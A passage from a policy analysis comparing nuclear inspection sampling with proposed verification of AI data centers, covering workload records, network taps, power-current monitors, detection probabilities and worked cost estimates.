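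No one has published a test in which skilled attackers try to defeat the taps, the manifest and the evaluation environment working together. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a smaller pilot, which combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical comparison that allows for small numerical differences. It may therefore show that the parts work together before anyone has shown that exact replay works on a full-sized system.

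## Cost and detection compared, with a worked data center example

Inspectors have used mailbox declarations in South Carolina and Ohio, and later at many fuel plants. The scheme for centrifuge plants was only a calculation, and nobody has yet tried the AI schemes on a whole data center. The table therefore compares results with designs, which tend to look better because their problems haven't yet shown up in practice. The last three rows show how well each case meets the conditions for trusting a sample.

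| | Columbia trial | Ohio downblending | Centrifuge plan | Routine fuel plants | Chip inventories (proposed) | Workload records (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator declares | Cylinders, finished assemblies | Cylinders feeding the cascade | Stored and connected cylinders | Receipts, stocks, products, shipments | Chips and their locations | Hashes of traffic, with a manifest |
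| When | Usually the next day | The same day | Daily or in near real time | Normally daily | Before each move | Hashes at once, manifest possibly later |
| How long it stays checkable | Seven days planned, later four, often less | 18 to 186 hours | 11 to 32 days in store | One to three working days | Years, plus a hold after removal | As long as the operator keeps the data |
| Independent evidence | Very little | Scales, cameras, seals, gas samples | Cameras | Suppliers' figures | Factory records, power use | Network taps, re-execution, sensors |
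| Every item available? | Partly | Mostly | Assumed | Only if the hold outlasts the notice | Yes, for declared chips | Yes, for recorded work |
| Declared before the choice? | Mostly, with a gap of a day | Mostly, with a gap of hours | Yes | Yes, unless the state delays entries | Yes | Yes for traffic; the manifest needs its own hash |
| Unaltered before the check? | Doubtful in the first three hours | Yes, scales and cameras would show a change | Depends on the cameras | Depends on the notice | Needs cameras at the doors | Yes, the hash fixes the content |

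Most of the weaknesses in the nuclear columns involve timing. Assemblies left the store early, mailbox entries arrived late, and inspectors took hours to get from the gate to the items. Inspectors can't sample an assembly after it has left.

If the operator keeps the data behind the hashes, inspectors can sample March's workload records in October. They don't have to be on site while the workload runs, and the operator gains nothing by waiting to cheat until after the last visit of the year.

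An inspector who measures a fuel assembly is testing the uranium itself, while a workload record only describes work that has already happened. Inspectors can check whether the record is consistent with the network traffic and with a rerun of the computation. Keeping the record longer won't help them detect work that it omits.

### Sampling 109.5 million records

Suppose a data center has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, or 100,000 chips in all. The operator makes one record per server per hour and commits to each record before it knows which ones inspectors will choose. That gives 12,500 × 8,760 = 109.5 million records a year.

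Suppose the operator trains a forbidden model on 1,250 of the servers for 30 days and records the work as customer service. This produces 1,250 × 720 = 900,000 false records, or 0.82% of the year's total. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the hidden run takes roughly 10²⁵ calculations, the size that Shavit's scheme was meant to catch.

The sampling formula that Cankaya uses, turned round, gives the number of checks needed for a detection probability P when a fraction p of the records is false:

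n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0082 and a 50% chance, n is 84. The table repeats the calculation for smaller violations and for a weaker test.

| Servers misdeclared for 30 days | False records | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 50% chance if the test recognises one false record in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 900,000 | 84 | 363 | 843 |
| 100 | 72,000 | 1,050 | 4,600 | 10,500 |
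| 10 | 7,200 | 10,500 | 45,600 | 105,400 |

Eighty-four checks are very few for a site of this size. Ten hidden servers are much harder to find than the hidden training run, but they could do less than 1% of its work in the same time. Whether inspectors need to find them depends on the agreement. They hardly matter if it limits only large training runs, but they could run a banned model for a month.

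The last column multiplies the number of checks by ten, which is probably too optimistic. It assumes that inspectors have a separate one-in-ten chance of spotting each false record they check. An operator would more likely find one good disguise and use it for every false record. If inspectors can see through one disguise in ten, they have a 10% chance of catching the operator, however many records they check.

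Inspectors could also check records every month instead of waiting until the end of the year. Checking seven records a month still adds up to 84 checks. In the month of the violation, 10% of the records are false, so that month's seven checks have a 52% chance of including at least one false record. In this example, prompt detection therefore takes no more checks than late detection.

Stored records also become more useful when inspectors learn something new. Suppose an employee reports in October that ten servers did forbidden work in March. Without the tip, inspectors would need about 10,500 checks across the whole year's records for an even chance of finding any of that work. Searching March alone takes 867 checks for the same chance, and if the employee can also name the hall, which holds 500 servers, it takes 35. At a fuel plant, the same tip would come months after the assemblies had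 left. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### Work that leaves no record

The operator might instead do the work without recording it. Inspectors expect a record for every hour on a declared server, so they would notice an empty hour. But the operator could use servers that inspectors don't know about, or run hidden work alongside declared work. For example, a server might finish an hour's declared requests in 50 minutes and train a forbidden model in the other ten. Its record would be accurate but incomplete, and re-executing the declared requests would give the right answers.

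Sampling the records finds none of this, whether inspectors check 84 or all 109.5 million. They have to catch the work in some other way, such as by visiting. The formula that Boyer and colleagues used for undeclared cylinders applies here too. If the violation lasts 30 days, visits come on independent random days, and any inspector who arrives during the violation will see it, then the chance of detection with r visits a year is

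P = 1 − (1 − 30/365)^r

Nine visits give a 54% chance of detection, and 35 give 95%. In this calculation, detecting ten hidden servers takes as many visits as detecting 1,250, as long as inspectors would notice either number.

That last assumption is generous. An inspector walking through a server hall might notice an undeclared rack or an extra cable, but can't see what the machines are computing. To recognise a hidden workload on a declared server, inspectors would have to examine its memory or measure its activity while the workload was running.

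### What notice does to a computing inspection

An operator who learns that inspectors are coming may stop or hide the work. If inspectors who visit during the violation find it only with probability c, 30/365 becomes c × 30/365, as in the centrifuge calculation.

| Chance that a visit during the violation still finds it | Visits a year for a 50% chance | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
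| 100% | 9 | 35 |
| 80% | 11 | 45 |
| 50% | 17 | 72 |
| 10% | 84 | 363 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The bottom rows are the realistic ones for hidden workloads. An operator can stop a program in seconds. With two hours' notice, it could also overwrite the chips' working memory, which Cankaya estimates takes tens of minutes. Overwriting disks takes hours, but a careful operator would keep the hidden work off them.

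A fuel plant can make up for a day's notice by holding its assemblies for longer, but a data center has no equivalent for a hidden computation. Any warning is too long if it gives the operator time to stop the computation, and that warning includes the time inspectors take to walk from the gate. In Ohio an hour's delay did little harm, because scales and cameras would have recorded any change in the feed room. In a data center without such instruments, inspectors who arrived unannounced but took an hour to reach the racks would probably find every server doing its declared work.

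Hardware is much harder to hide than workloads. Nobody can carry 1,250 servers out of a building in two hours without the cameras at the doors recording it. If the undeclared servers stay all year, a single visit will find them if inspectors look in the right room. A longer warning would give the operator time to set up dummy servers, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme. Short-notice inspections therefore work fairly well for checking a chip inventory, but they are a poor way to catch workloads unless something else has been recording between visits.

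### A sensor that never leaves

One candidate is a sensor on each chip's power supply. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a small language model for users, and it raised an alarm when the current looked different. The program needed no examples of forbidden work, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

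Kimpson then hid training inside the permitted work by alternating between the two. The hidden episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It also recognised training run as a second program alongside the permitted work, which re-execution would miss. An always-on monitor of this quality would already have detected the training if an operator stopped it only when inspectors reached the gate.

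Kimpson used only one chip and one small model, and didn't test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise until the alarm stayed silent. The operator might also tamper with the monitor's training, because inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator could slip in some training during the recording. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. That minute and a half, in about half an hour of recording, was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still detected undisguised training, so testing it with a known example wouldn't have exposed the fault.

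The gamma-ray detector in Ohio had a similar weakness, because its users calibrated it with the operator's figures. In both cases, inspectors need a reference that the operator can't influence, or at least a way to check what the chip was doing while they recorded it.

Less detailed measurements are much weaker. In the case study from *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a power meter combined with declarations and re-execution, but without on-site sensing, did little to limit undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart suggest making hidden training less useful instead of trying to detect it. Inspectors would limit how much data can pass in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still serve customers, since text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

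### The price of a false alarm

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is excellent for one chip, but across the illustrative data center's 100,000 chips it would produce about 273,000 false alarms a day. If inspectors answered each alarm by re-executing one server-hour of work, they would need about 11,400 servers running all the time, nearly as many as they were monitoring.

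A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, and the true rate could be much lower. Even if it were forty times lower, there would be about 6,800 alarms a day, and answering them would occupy 284 servers, or 2.3% of the site.

Inspectors looking for a month-long violation don't need to react within three seconds, so they could ignore brief alarms and investigate only the chips that spend an unusually large share of the day in alarm. An operator could respond by spreading the hidden work thinly over many chips, but that would slow the work down. The agreement would have to specify how much hidden work to tolerate.

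Human investigations would cost far more. If one alarm in 10,000 led to a visit, the higher rate would mean 27 visits a day to a single site. The threshold for sending people probably affects the budget more than the price of the sensor does.

### Where the money would go

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. This target is based on what Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept, not on measured verification costs. For the illustrative site, with chips at about $30,000 each, 10% is $300 million and 1% is $30 million.

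The network taps look cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya prices the main parts for the outside cables of a 200,000-chip data center at $885,000, which covers about 150 programmable processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. The estimate allows for a hundred times as much traffic as the chatbot answers alone would produce. Taps inside the building cost more because the chips exchange far more data with each other and with their storage than with customers.

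Inspectors also have to stop the operator from sending data around the taps, for example by radio or through the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors, at $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, not including guards and inspections. Each rack costs about $4 million.

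The table lists these estimates alongside the costs of storage and re-execution. The last row comes from the worked example and assumes that inspectors repeat each server-hour at its original speed.

| Item | Share of the cost of the site or its hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on outside cables | About 0.01% | Cankaya |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3–0.5% | Cankaya |
| Taps between groups of chips | 0.2–1.5% | Cankaya |
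| Enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors | 0.1–0.5% | MIRI |
| One year of stored traffic | Under 1% | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Re-execution of 10,500 to 105,400 server-hours | 0.01–0.1% | Worked example |

The highest figures add up to about 3.6%, which is within the target but above the ideal. Without the two kinds of internal tap, the total is about 1.6%. These sums are rough because the shares don't all use the same base. Cankaya wrote or co-wrote every published estimate in the table, including MIRI's, and argues that such a system is feasible. An outside engineering firm with a prototype might get quite different numbers.

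Storage is the cost most likely to fall. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips answering customers at full speed would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill 45,000 large hard drives costing €22.5 million. That price excludes spare copies and the computers to run the drives. But the estimate pessimistically assumes that each word or part of a word travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. Storing only the text and rebuilding the formatting when inspectors ask for it would save most of the space.

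These drives play the same role as the fuel plant's storeroom. A fuel plant that doubles its holding time needs twice the floor space and delivers its orders later. A data center that keeps its records for two years instead of one needs more drives, but this doesn't delay its answers to customers.

The inspectors have to store the hashes, which would take 200 petabytes if each packet were hashed separately. Hashing packets in groups of a hundred would reduce that to two petabytes, but inspectors would then have to reproduce a hundred packets for each check. Grouping also protects the operator's secrets. If a hash covered a single word in a standard format, inspectors could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible words in advance and look up which word produced each hash.

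Re-execution takes little computing because the sample is small. Checking 10,500 server-hours in a year would occupy little more than one server, and checking 105,400 would occupy 12 of the site's 12,500. Imitating the original chips' rounding on other hardware would take at least ten times as much computing, which would bring the larger sample to about 1% of the site. Zero-knowledge proofs would also be practical at this rate. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a mid-sized model. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. The same assurance for a model a hundred times larger would take about 1,000 chips.

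Holding removed chips for inspection would cost little in an ordinary year. At the failure rate in the supercomputer study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. If each were held for two weeks, about 17 would be in storage at any time, most of them broken. Holding chips would cost more during an upgrade. If the operator wanted to sell 50,000 old chips at $10,000 each, a two-week hold would delay $500 million in sales and, at 10% annual interest, cost about $1.9 million.

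Interrupting the work is much more expensive. Cankaya puts the revenue of a 256-chip unit at about $100,000 a day, which is $39 million a day for the whole illustrative site. Pausing every server for two hours on each of nine visits a year, so that inspectors could examine the memory before it changed, would cost about $29 million in lost revenue, or roughly 1% of the price of the chips. Pausing a random tenth of the servers would cost a tenth as much. If a badly made tap took the site offline for a day, the lost revenue would exceed the cost of all the taps on the site's outside cables.

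Taking hardware apart can use up the budget just as quickly. MIRI considers destroying racks in a laboratory to look for hidden transmitters. Ten racks would cost about $40 million, and if the operator had doctored one rack in twenty, a sample of ten would have only a 40% chance of including a doctored rack.

Visits are cheap for a site this large. Suppose four inspectors spend five days on each visit, including travel, at $2,000 per person per day. Each visit then costs $40,000. Nine visits a year cost $360,000, and 35 cost $1.4 million, which is less than 0.05% of the price of the chips. Secrecy and a shortage of trained inspectors would limit the number of visits long before money did.

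Inspections cost more relative to the chips at small sites. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would cover sites with little more than $500,000 worth of chips. Nine visits a year to a site of that size would cost 72% as much as its chips, and one visit would cost 8%. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports because inspections take so much labour.
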